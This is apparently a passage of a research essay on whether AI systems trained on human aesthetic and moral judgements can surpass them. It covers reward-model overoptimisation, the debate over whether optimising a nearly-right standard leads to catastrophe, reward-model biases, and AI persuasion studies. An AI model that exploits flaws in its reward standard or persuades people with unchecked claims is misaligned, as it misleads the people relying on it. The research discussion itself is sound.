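Reaching the ceiling means that the expert rated the stories as highly as if it had marked every one during training. It can't show that they were better in ways the expert couldn't recognise, and nobody checked whether human readers liked them. The ceiling also depended on the researchers stopping the training by hand, because Qwen's stories became more and more alike when it trained for too long on the expert's own marks. Consulting the judge again makes a proxy match the judge more closely, but it doesn't correct the judge's own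 weaknesses.

### The dispute over faces

All these experiments involve limited searches by fairly modest systems. Some researchers worry about what a far more capable AI would do with a standard that was nearly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. He meant that an AI pursuing a description of what people want could produce a worthless future if the description left out a single component. If it left out boredom, for example, the AI might repeat one perfect moment forever.

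Grace replies that one could just as well call faces fragile, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet programs that have learned to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace thinks people make the same sort of mistake when they try to write down human values from memory and leave out boredom. A program that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and they shrink as it gets more data. AI has learned what faces look like better than most people can draw them. Grace argues that if it learned her values that well, it could plausibly carry them out better than she does.

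She is right that leaving something out differs from getting its importance slightly wrong. Suppose someone has 100 free hours to divide between friends and music, and the value of the time is the square root of the two amounts multiplied together. The best division is 50 hours each, with a value of 50. An AI that slightly overrates friends and gives them 60 hours achieves a value of about 49. An AI that leaves out music gives friends all 100 hours and achieves a value of 0.

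But a learned standard can have errors other than slightly wrong weights. The flawed reward model in the table above was almost indistinguishable from the sound one on ordinary pictures, yet it still ruined the search. More data reduces the average error on typical cases, but a search for the highest score leads to untypical ones, where the error can still be large.

A face generator also learns from photographs of real faces, whereas there are no photographs of ideal societies, so an AI would have to learn about them largely from people's opinions. And the generator is better than people at drawing faces, which most people do badly, but not at recognising them, so it shows only that an AI can create better than people without judging better.

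Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objected that Grace's faces are the wrong test. He predicted that if a program scored images by how much they resemble a face, the image with the highest possible score would not look human. The faces that impressed Grace were ordinary samples, generated without a search for an extreme score. Nobody in the exchange ran the experiment, but the melted tennis rackets and extra limbs that image generators produce make his prediction believable.

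Others answered that people don't use face generators in that way. One of them had StyleGAN2, a well-known generator, produce the face at the centre of its range, where its random inputs are most probable, and the result was a normal human face. This is a fair defence of the generator, but it supports Grace less than it seems to, because the most typical essay is not the best one. An AI that is supposed to do better than its examples has to aim at something other than the typical, so it needs some measure of what is better, and Soares's objection applies to that measure. Developers also train image generators on the scores of reward models, so the practice he describes is already common in a mild form.

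A more interesting reply is that an agent need not maximise its own concepts. Someone who wants a good friend doesn't look for the person or object that would most strongly trigger their sense of friendliness. They care about the friend, and would consider it a disaster to be fooled by something that exploited that sense. Perhaps an AI could value good outcomes in the same way. This description of people seems right, and it shows that imperfect concepts alone don't lead to disaster. It is less clear how to build such an AI. A system that generates a million plans and carries out the one with the highest score will behave as Soares fears, whatever its designers hoped it would care about.

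Limiting the search is easier. Gao and colleagues' curves all rise before they fall, so moderate optimisation of an imperfect standard did improve the results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) similarly gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes in a complex world provably causes a catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would have been safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable results. The right amount is hard to know, however. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold model, and a developer with a gold model for beauty or moral rightness wouldn't need the proxy.

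One participant suspected that the image that most strongly activates a person's own face detection would look monstrous too. If so, an AI could go wrong even with an exact copy of a person's reactions. By searching hard enough for whatever produced the strongest reaction, it might find something the person would be horrified to have chosen.

Ronny Fernandez, who had asked Soares for his view, pointed out another difference. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so when a generator gets one wrong, somebody notices and the developers can correct it. People are much worse at recognising good worlds. A plan for society might look wonderful to everyone who evaluates it and still turn out to be awful, and an AI that learned from their evaluations would rate it highly too. This is the strongest objection to Grace's analogy, because it doesn't depend on an extreme search or on any fault in the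 learning. It is the second gap that Gao and colleagues did not measure. Mistakes about worlds are also harder to undo. A website can show one face made of green goo in every million without much harm, but a government that follows one terrible plan in a million might not be able to recover from it.

Beauty could resemble either case. If subjectivism is true, people can notice a generator's failures as easily as they notice a missing nose. If Hume is right, a generator trained on hurried raters' choices might produce many pictures of glowing sunsets that the raters all love but a good critic finds trite.

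## Do AI systems trained on human taste exceed it in tests?

The easiest test of a model of taste is whether it can predict which pictures people prefer, and even old models do this fairly well. Zhang and Kreiman, in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, describe a 2021 experiment in which a network built to recognise objects learned to predict how much people liked paintings. *EZCAM* (2026), a study of AI that takes photographs, used 1,609 judgements in which somebody preferred one of two images. A version of LAION's model matched 87.9 per cent of them. Combining it with two other models raised this only to 88.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the remaining 12 per cent must be the models' mistakes, but people also disagree about pictures, so no model can match everyone's preferences.

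### How hard is it to beat one person?

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes two standards for a model that predicts a panel's average rating. The first is how closely a typical rater agrees with the average of the other raters. The second is how closely a perfect model of the raters' shared opinion would agree with that average. The second standard is higher because such a model would have none of an individual rater's quirks.

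Suppose a share *ρ* of the variation in single ratings comes from what people see alike in the pictures, and the rest from individual taste and noise. In the standard statistical model, the perfect model's correlation with the average of *k* ratings is

$$C_k = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

and a typical person's correlation with the average of *k* other people is √*ρ* × *C*<sub>*k*</sub>. If *ρ* is .25 and there are 25 raters, the perfect model scores .94 and the typical person .47. A mediocre model that correlates at .60 with shared taste would score .57 and beat the typical person comfortably.

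A model outperforms a typical person whenever its correlation with shared taste is above √*ρ*. The more people disagree, the smaller *ρ* is, so individuals are easiest to outperform on subjects where taste varies most. Some models still do worse than a typical person. The street photographs in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* had a *ρ* of .138, which implies that a typical person would have scored about .27. The study's model scored .25, against a ceiling of .74.

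The formula also applies to the face ratings that Grandas and colleagues collected. A typical person's ratings correlated at .59 with everyone else's average, and the best AI models' at about .75. If that average was nearly free of noise, *ρ* was about .35, and the average of two people would have correlated with it at .72, of three at .78 and of ten at .92. The models therefore predicted the panel's average better than a typical person judging alone, but the average of three or more people would have predicted it better still.

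These models also capture the average taste of a group better than the taste of any one person in it. Bethi and colleagues found that their models of art ratings predicted the average ratings of five people much better than those of any single rater, with correlations of only .27 to .40 for individuals.

### When the panel is wrong

None of this tells us whether the panel's average is right. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, found a case where it probably isn't. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated all of them. In fact half were photographs of real people. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions asked about the fidelity or quality of the image. A photograph doesn't become sharper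 or more lifelike because its subject is good-looking, so this looks like a systematic error. (The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference, where it is harder to call it an error at all.)

Reward models have the same bias. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 features of faces one at a time, and in four of the five reward models they tested, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, at .49 to .68. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions and was not trained on preferences, showed no such pattern. The researchers also prompted the image generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face". It could produce such faces, which another model rated at .15 on a scale of attractiveness from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjustment to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1, the faces averaged .87.

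A test on new choices by similar raters would count this bias in the models' favour, as with the garish sunsets. Mannering and colleagues reduced the bias by subtracting the part of each score that rose with attractiveness. For the reward model HPSv3 and one generator's pictures, this cut the correlation from .33 to .09. The corrected model may judge image quality better than the raters, but the researchers had to identify the bias first. Other shared biases may go unnoticed for longer. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising pictures for one reward model made them show more skin, while optimising for two others turned varied groups of people white.

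### Blind tests of poems and stories

In blind tests, people have often liked AI work at least as much as human work. In a 2024 experiment by Porter and Machery, 230 people rated ten poems, half by human poets and half by AI, before guessing who wrote each one. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalysed the data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) and reported that the AI poems got higher ratings.

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test in Czech, which makes up very little of the text that AI models learn from. For each of 16 published poems, the researchers gave GPT-4.5 the first part, asked for one more stanza, and compared the result with the poet's own next stanza. The 126 readers identified the author correctly 45.8 per cent of the time, and on average they liked the AI stanzas at least as much as the human ones.

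Few of these readers were experts, and AI poems may have an advantage because they are easy to read. One of the Czech poems is an anti-war piece in free verse about two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum. GPT-4.5 continued it in simple rhymes close to stock love poetry. According to a comment on Read's newsletter essay, *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, the critic I. A. Richards gave Cambridge students poems without the authors' names in the 1920s. The students preferred the mediocre poems and dismissed the difficult ones as incoherent. So inexperienced readers were choosing easier poems over better ones long before AI wrote any. If Hume is right about who can judge, the AI poems have passed only a test of popularity.

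Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested experts as well. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions, which included twenty sample excerpts from each author. In a second condition, they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared unlabelled human and AI passages, and no writer judged their own work.

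The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. The figures for the first condition were calculated from the published odds ratios.

| Readers | Prompted AI closer in style | Prompted AI better written | Fine-tuned AI closer in style | Fine-tuned AI better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 29 | 27 | 74 | 58 |
| Lay readers | 51 | 57 | 80 | 70 |

Lay readers judged the prompted models' writing better than the human writers', while experts judged it much worse. The experts also agreed with one another more about the quality of these passages, scoring .41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, compared with .08 for the lay readers. This is some evidence that the experts were responding to something in the writing, though they might also have agreed because they learned the same rules in similar programmes.

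Fine-tuning largely removed the conflict. Experts now preferred the AI passages too, by a margin plausibly between 52 and 63 per cent. The fine-tuned models also used fewer clichés, and an AI-text detector flagged only 3 per cent of their passages, compared with 97 per cent of the prompted ones.

This is the best evidence so far that AI can beat skilled people at making something, as judged by other skilled people. But the writers it beat were not the ones it had learned from. The fine-tuned models were trained on everything an author had published, while the competing writers were given twenty excerpts and paid $75. Nobody asked readers to choose between an AI passage and one by the original author, which is the comparison needed to show that a model surpassed the author it learned from. There was also only one passage from a fine-tuned model per author, and 450 words can't show whether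 a model could sustain a novel.

A quiz that *The New York Times* ran in March 2026 drew far more readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 took part and 54 per cent preferred the AI text. The percentage is precise because so many people took part, but the quiz seems to have had only five pairs of passages, and a different five might have reversed such a small lead. The blogger mleddy (2026) points out in *AI or Humans?* that Claude had also picked the human passages before writing its own version of each. Claude therefore had a finished passage to work from, unlike the human authors.

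The results for pictures are more even. Chen and colleagues analysed a 2024 online test in which 11,123 people saw 50 pictures, 26 of them by AI. The median participant correctly identified 60 per cent as human or AI. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both by AI. Picking at random would have given 52 per cent of people an AI favourite, and the actual share ranged from 47 per cent among those most hostile to AI art to 60 per cent among those keenest on it. AI enthusiasts had submitted the AI pictures, presumably choosing their best, so human taste also helped select them. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, viewers liked the AI images more, though such a result depends on which human pictures the researchers put beside them.

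### Telling people who made it

Labels saying who wrote a text change how judges rate it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took thirty versions of a story from *Exercises in Style*, a book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same trivial story in 99 ways. They had GPT-4 write its own versions in the same thirty styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which version matched each style better. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels, and a third saw the labels swapped. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

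| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People's slight preference for GPT-4 disappeared when they saw true labels. The gap between true and swapped labels was 34 percentage points for the AI models and 14 for people.

A label doesn't change how well a passage imitates Cockney, so a judge whose answers shift with the label is making mistakes. We can tell this without a criterion for good style. By this measure, the AI models were worse judges than the people. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models learned a human prejudice against machine-made art in training and then exaggerated it. In a second study, 14 models judged one another's versions, and the average gap was 26 points.

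Labels are sometimes relevant. A person who is asked which of two poems about grief moves them more may reasonably care whether anyone felt the grief.

Read thinks that a similar prejudice distorts blind tests. He argues that people guess from the style which passage is human and then prefer it because they believe a human wrote it, and that AI wins because they guess wrong. Chen and colleagues' data fit this quite well. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the figure was similar whether a person or an AI had made it. But the data fit equally well with the idea that people like a picture first and then conclude that only a human could have made it.

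Haverals and Martin's experiment suggests that Read's explanation is incomplete. Participants in the group without labels saw no mention of AI, so they had little reason to wonder about it, and they still chose GPT-4's version 55 per cent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only unlabelled passages, so it is still unknown whether readers would prefer the fine-tuned imitations of famous authors if they knew what they were reading.

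### Asking for something ugly

Artists often want a picture to be harsh, blurred or bleak. In a study for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Guo and colleagues tested how AI handles such requests, using ten image generators, seven reward models and 300 captions. A language model rewrote each caption to include several qualities that people usually mark down, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or gloom. Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the rewritten caption. The reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the picture that fitted it better should have scored higher.

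BLIP, another model that matches images with captions and has had no training on preferences, chose correctly 96.5 per cent of the time, and CLIP 91.3 per cent. The reward model ImageReward scored 76.2 per cent and HPSv3 only 38.1, which is worse than chance. A larger AI model supplied the correct answers, but these agreed well with people's answers in a check, and ordinary errors in them could not explain a gap this wide. Several of the reward models began as copies of BLIP or CLIP, so they could presumably tell which picture fitted the caption before they were trained on human preferences, and they were worse at it afterwards.

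The results for emotions were similar. The researchers edited happy pictures to express anger, fear or sadness, changing as little else as possible. When the caption called for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy version higher 81 per cent of the time, while BLIP got 96 per cent right.

To test whether the problem was that the AI pictures were poor examples of ugliness, Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs from a photography site, all deliberately made with effects such as blur or grain. They had a generator make a clean picture of the same subject from a caption that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both pictures against a caption that asked for the effect. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. For photographs that imitated worn or damaged film, the gap was 13.2. Guo and colleagues report that famous paintings also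 score badly, with Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* getting 1.73 from HPSv3.

Generators that train on such scores can develop the same biases. DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux trained partly on HPSv2.1, produced a picture that fitted the rewritten caption better than the ordinary one only about 36 per cent of the time. Guo and colleagues also compared three preference-trained generators with their original versions. Two followed the unusual requests significantly less often than the originals, and the third showed no clear drop. The failure is avoidable, since Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual requests well and also makes attractive pictures when people want them. Flux Krea, which was trained on the taste of one small team instead of the public's, also did better than the other versions of Flux.

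Guo and colleagues accept that the reward models find pictures that most people like, as their makers intended. HPSv3 may well beat most individuals at that. But it is worse than almost anyone who can read the caption at judging whether a picture is what the user asked for. Both results come from the same training, and a company that reports only the first will mislead its customers about the model's taste.

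### The same ratings with different feelings

Abe and colleagues compared beauty ratings of 347 photographs by people and AI models, and found that the AI average came closer to the human average than a typical person did. Each of 511 people rated 18 of the photographs, and also named the three emotions they felt most strongly and clicked on an outline of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

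People and models agreed about many emotions. Both associated joy and satisfaction with beautiful pictures, and disgust and disappointment with less beautiful ones. But only the models strongly associated beauty with awe and entrancement. Surprise and sympathy went with lower beauty ratings in people, while in the models they were either unrelated to beauty or positively associated with it.

The models' answers about the body hardly matched people's. People reported more sensation in the upper abdomen when a picture was beautiful, and no reliable difference anywhere else. The models showed no such link, and most associated beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet. People associated arousal, meaning how stirred up a picture makes someone feel, with sensations in the lower abdomen, while the models associated it with sensations in much of the body.

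The models have no abdomen, so they can only guess what people feel, and their guesses were inaccurate. Abe and colleagues think people rarely describe internal sensations, which leaves little text to learn from. They also mention that Anthropic had trained Claude not to imply that it has a body. The methods differed too, since people clicked on an outline while the models gave a number for each of seven body parts. Newer models might do better.

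Arousal is a weak point in other tests too. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports correlations of .9 or more between GPT-4o's ratings and people's on many scales, but lower ones for arousal. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) measured how closely a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with a human panel, as a percentage of the agreement between the panel's two halves. The model scored at least 98 per cent for joy, sadness, disgust and how pleasant a picture felt, but only 56 to 68 per cent for arousal. The real shortfall is probably larger, because a perfect model would agree with the whole panel more closely than the panel's two noisy halves agree with each other.

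So a model can rate beauty much as people do without capturing what beauty feels like to them. This may not matter for predicting an average rating, but it could matter for a picture that people love because it makes their stomachs turn over, if the picture has none of the features people usually mention when they write about beauty.

Abe and colleagues suggest that the models connect awe with beauty because writers on aesthetics do, whereas the people in the study seem to have linked it with fear. (They chose from a list in Japanese, where the word may have different connotations.) The models' answers were wrong as predictions of the panel's. If the writers understand beauty better than the panel does, the models may have learned something from them that the panel would come to agree with, but we can't tell that from the experiment.

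### Tests with an outside criterion

Later events can provide a standard that doesn't depend on a panel's opinions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which of two research papers from the same field and period would receive more citations. They used about 720,000 pairs, and the models received only titles, abstracts and dates.

Training raised the best model's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 per cent, slightly above the much larger GPT-5.4 at 81.6. A correct answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed, so guessing would have scored about 25 per cent. On papers that appeared after the period covered by its training, the model scored 83.1 per cent. It also identified which of two conference submissions reviewers had marked higher 88.5 per cent of the time, although it had never trained on reviews.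 The gains held when both papers were linked to the same academic or dealt with very similar topics, so the model was not relying only on famous names or fashionable subjects.

Tong and colleagues liken citations to the joint verdict of Hume's qualified judges. Citations are a better check than a panel's first impressions, because researchers usually cite work after trying to use it. But some papers are cited often because many people happen to need them, and a paper from 2025 has had little time to be used and cited.

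The study still doesn't show AI outperforming human judgement. The main comparisons were with other AI models, so we don't know how well experienced scientists would have done. The model also learned from citations, not from anyone's opinion of which papers were good. It is therefore more like a formula fitted to the psychiatric patients' actual diagnoses than one of Goldberg's models of a clinician. Researchers would still need to train a model on reviewers' marks alone and test whether it predicted citations better than those marks did. If it did, it would have outperformed the judgements it learned from by a measure the reviewers could accept.

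Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose research ideas that the first would rate highly. Three other AI models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version in 81.5 per cent of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, so this shows only that a model can be trained to produce ideas that other models rate more highly.

For art, the nearest equivalent to later citation is lasting reputation. A researcher could train a model on reviews of Paris exhibitions from the 1870s and check whether its ranking of the painters was closer to later critics' rankings than the reviewers' own was. The model would have to be trained only on texts and pictures of the time, because today's language models have already been trained on accounts of what became of the Impressionists. Even if it succeeded, a sceptic could still say that it had predicted which painters museums would go on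 showing, rather than which were better. The same doubt remains about Homer, despite his two thousand years of admirers.

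## Do AI systems trained on moral judgements judge better than people?

The best-known early attempt to teach an AI moral judgement was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put online in October 2021 alongside a paper called *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Anyone could type in an action and get a verdict. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

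In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training Delphi on 1.7 million verdicts about everyday situations, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. Its answers on new situations matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4, which had not had this training. Training on a thousandth of the verdicts brought Delphi most of the way to that accuracy. Much of what it needed was probably already in the language model it was built on, as in weak-to-strong generalisation.

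These figures can't show that Delphi judged better than the crowd, because the crowd's verdict counted as correct. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) has the same limitation, because it scored models against people's moral ratings. It found that models learned those ratings faster, and chose fewer bad actions while learning, if their measure of similarity between actions matched people's.

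Delphi made some mistakes of its own. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Visitors to the website soon got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as the kind of query that Delphi could get wrong but people rarely would. Others probably came from the crowd's limited experience, such as judging it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where it causes offence.

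Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a standard that didn't come from the crowd. They combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 groups of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of all the statements, and about 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2 per cent. Perhaps Delphi had taken some of the original statements as descriptions of how the world treats poor people.

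### Does a crowd have moral knowledge?

Jiang and colleagues took their method from the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting people's verdicts on many cases and looking for the patterns behind them. Rawls later added that people should also use principles of justice to correct the verdicts, and he called this mutual adjustment reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues agree that a model built only from people's verdicts will pick up their shared prejudices. They present Delphi as a description of what people think, not as a source of moral truth.

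They also built a version that checked Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules and against its own verdicts on parts and paraphrases of the same case. It did 3.7 per cent better than Delphi on difficult queries from the website and 2 per cent worse at matching the original crowd verdicts. A developer who measured only agreement with the crowd would have concluded that the change made the system worse.

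*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares systems like Delphi to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. Such a program would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. The comparison seems right to the extent that people share the same moral errors. If researchers had trained Delphi on the verdicts of free citizens in a slave-owning society, it would have learned to call slavery acceptable, and it might have matched new verdicts from those citizens just as well.

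Copying an expert avoids the crowd's ignorance, but experts disagree with each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so choosing the ethicist meant taking a side.

### Rating the advice

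Delphi's verdicts were a few words long. Later language models also give reasons, which several researchers have asked people to rate. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked GPT-4 and 68 undergraduates why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a man at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. For each act, 286 American adults compared GPT-4's first answer with the best student answer, without knowing that a machine had written one of them. Asked which answer they agreed with more, they chose GPT-4's in about two more of the ten comparisons than they chose the student's. GPT-4 led by about three comparisons on intelligence and tied with the students on compassion.

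Both answers about the robbery called it wrong, so anyone who preferred GPT-4's answer preferred its explanation, not its verdict. GPT-4's answers were also a quarter longer on average. When Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 per cent of the participants picked it out more than half the time, and most of them mentioned its length or wording. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to style.

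Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in *The New York Times*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. The first version of the paper credited language models with "human-level expertise in moral reasoning" in some respects, according to Scientific American. The title of the published version refers only to *perceived* expertise. These dilemmas have no established correct answers, so "morally correct" can only mean that the raters thought so.

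Better raters and closer matching of style would improve such comparisons. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that used both. GPT-4 received one of Appiah's replies as an example of his writing, and people with experience of ethical decisions then compared how useful its advice and his were on twenty dilemmas. The results were similar to those of earlier studies.

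The models did worse when the cases included irrelevant facts. Kilov and colleagues asked six models and members of the public which features of a case mattered morally, how much, and why. Other people then compared the answers. On 12 cases from published research, no model did worse than the public, and GPT-4o's list of relevant features would beat the public's about 58 per cent of the time. They then used 12 unpublished cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models did significantly worse than the public at finding what mattered, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would beat the public's only about 41 per cent of the time. The published cases were easier because they left out almost everything irrelevant, and the models may also have seen them in training.

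Professional philosophers took part in the second experiment, and their answers were rated no higher than the public's. Philosophical training may not help with everyday cases, or it may help in ways that the raters, who were members of the public, couldn't recognise. If they couldn't, their ratings of the models are hard to trust too. All the models in these comparisons are also much less capable than those of late 2026, which might cope better with irrelevant detail.

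### Why approval is weak evidence

Advice that gives reasons can win people over whether or not the reasons are good. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June 2026, tested how persuasive AI is. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI assigned to argue for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

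The AI seems to have had an advantage because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when they were being misled. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only .05 with people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

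As far as the published accounts show, GPT-4o was not told to persuade anyone in the study with Appiah, so persuasion may have played a smaller part there. But its raters, much like Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, read a fluent argument for a conclusion and then reported whether they found it correct. If people can't detect false claims about public policy, which they could look up, they are unlikely to do better at detecting a subtle mistake about what someone owes an estranged brother.

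Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So most of the agreement people expressed right after the conversation was not a settled opinion, although some people may have forgotten good arguments along with bad ones.

### Asking the same question in different ways

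We can detect some moral errors without knowing the right answer or relying on anyone's approval. For example, a judge should not both support and oppose the same course of action. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* calls consistency an uncontroversial requirement, and found that an early version of ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice but still swayed its users.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, more than 1.3 million times in all. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, it tended to say "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. This bias scored .91 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the bias alone determines the answer). Listing "no" before "yes" reduced the score to about .49, so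 the model also tended to choose whichever answer came last. Letting it reason first reduced the score from .91 to about .21.

The problems in newer models were harder to spot. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only .08 on the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant which, the model favoured whichever letter meant "yes" by .42. Huang found at least one bias of this kind in every model he tested, and the newest models were not consistently the best. People's answers also shift with wording, but much less, according to earlier work that Huang cites. The models' bias is therefore either new or a much larger version of a human one.

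The models' underlying views were steadier. Huang also had them rate each option on a numerical scale, and had most of them say in their own words what they would do. The ratings and the answers mostly agreed, with a typical correlation of .87, and the form of the question mattered most where a model was nearly undecided. So a developer who requires a yes or a no may get a worse judgement than the model can give. The effect of the question's form also casts doubt on older tests. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' verdicts could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and conclude that earlier findings about models' moral views do not hold up.

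Models also show biases that psychologists first found in people. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with pairs of cases like this one. A deer is badly injured, and your friend is ready to put it down. In the first version, he will do it only if you tell him to. In the second, he will do it unless you stop him. A model that chooses not to intervene in either version lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second.

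The smaller of two Gemma models answered "no" twice in 55 per cent of 218 such pairs, and the larger in 30 per cent. For two Llama models, the figures were 49 and 11 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" twice in only 6 per cent of pairs, but it answered "yes" twice in 23 per cent, which is the opposite bias. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues picked cases likely to provoke the bias. They did not test people, but in an earlier study they cite, which used 13 pairs, models had a stronger omission bias than people did.

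Whether this is an error is debatable. Someone who thinks causing a harm is worse than allowing one, and who is torn about the deer, can refuse to intervene both times without contradiction. That reasoning can't justify both approving and opposing the same act. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that anyone who removes a model's biases has to make an ethical decision about which ones it should keep.

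Models exaggerate some other human tendencies. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked models whom a driverless car should save. Obeying the law raised a person's chance of being saved by about 40 percentage points when people chose, and by about 80 when most of the GPT-4o models chose. This is roughly what would happen if 70 per cent of people favoured the law-abiding and a model gave the popular answer nearly every time. But models don't exaggerate every preference. Being young raised the chance by about 20 points when the models chose, against 50 when people did. People are also more willing to sacrifice one person to save several from a distance than by pushing him with their own hands, and two much older models in *A moral Turing test* reproduced this difference.

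### Moral mistakes and mistakes of taste

Moral errors are easier to establish than errors of taste when they involve a contradiction. Someone who likes a painting one day but not the next may just be in a different mood. But someone who says everyone has the right to own property, and then denies it to the homeless, has to name a relevant difference or give up one of the two judgements. Moral judgements also depend more often on checkable facts, such as whether a treatment works or whether a policy would cut jobs. An AI that knows more of these facts could correct the people it learned from while accepting all their values.

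In other ways moral error is harder to establish. A person who follows bad moral advice may never find out it was bad, because it harms somebody else, whereas a person who buys the wrong picture will probably notice after a few months of looking at it. Delphi's judgements sometimes denied the rights of homeless or foreign people, and most of the people who rated its training cases belonged to neither group. Raters may also benefit from a moral error they share, as the citizens of a slave-owning society did, which gives them a reason not to look for it.

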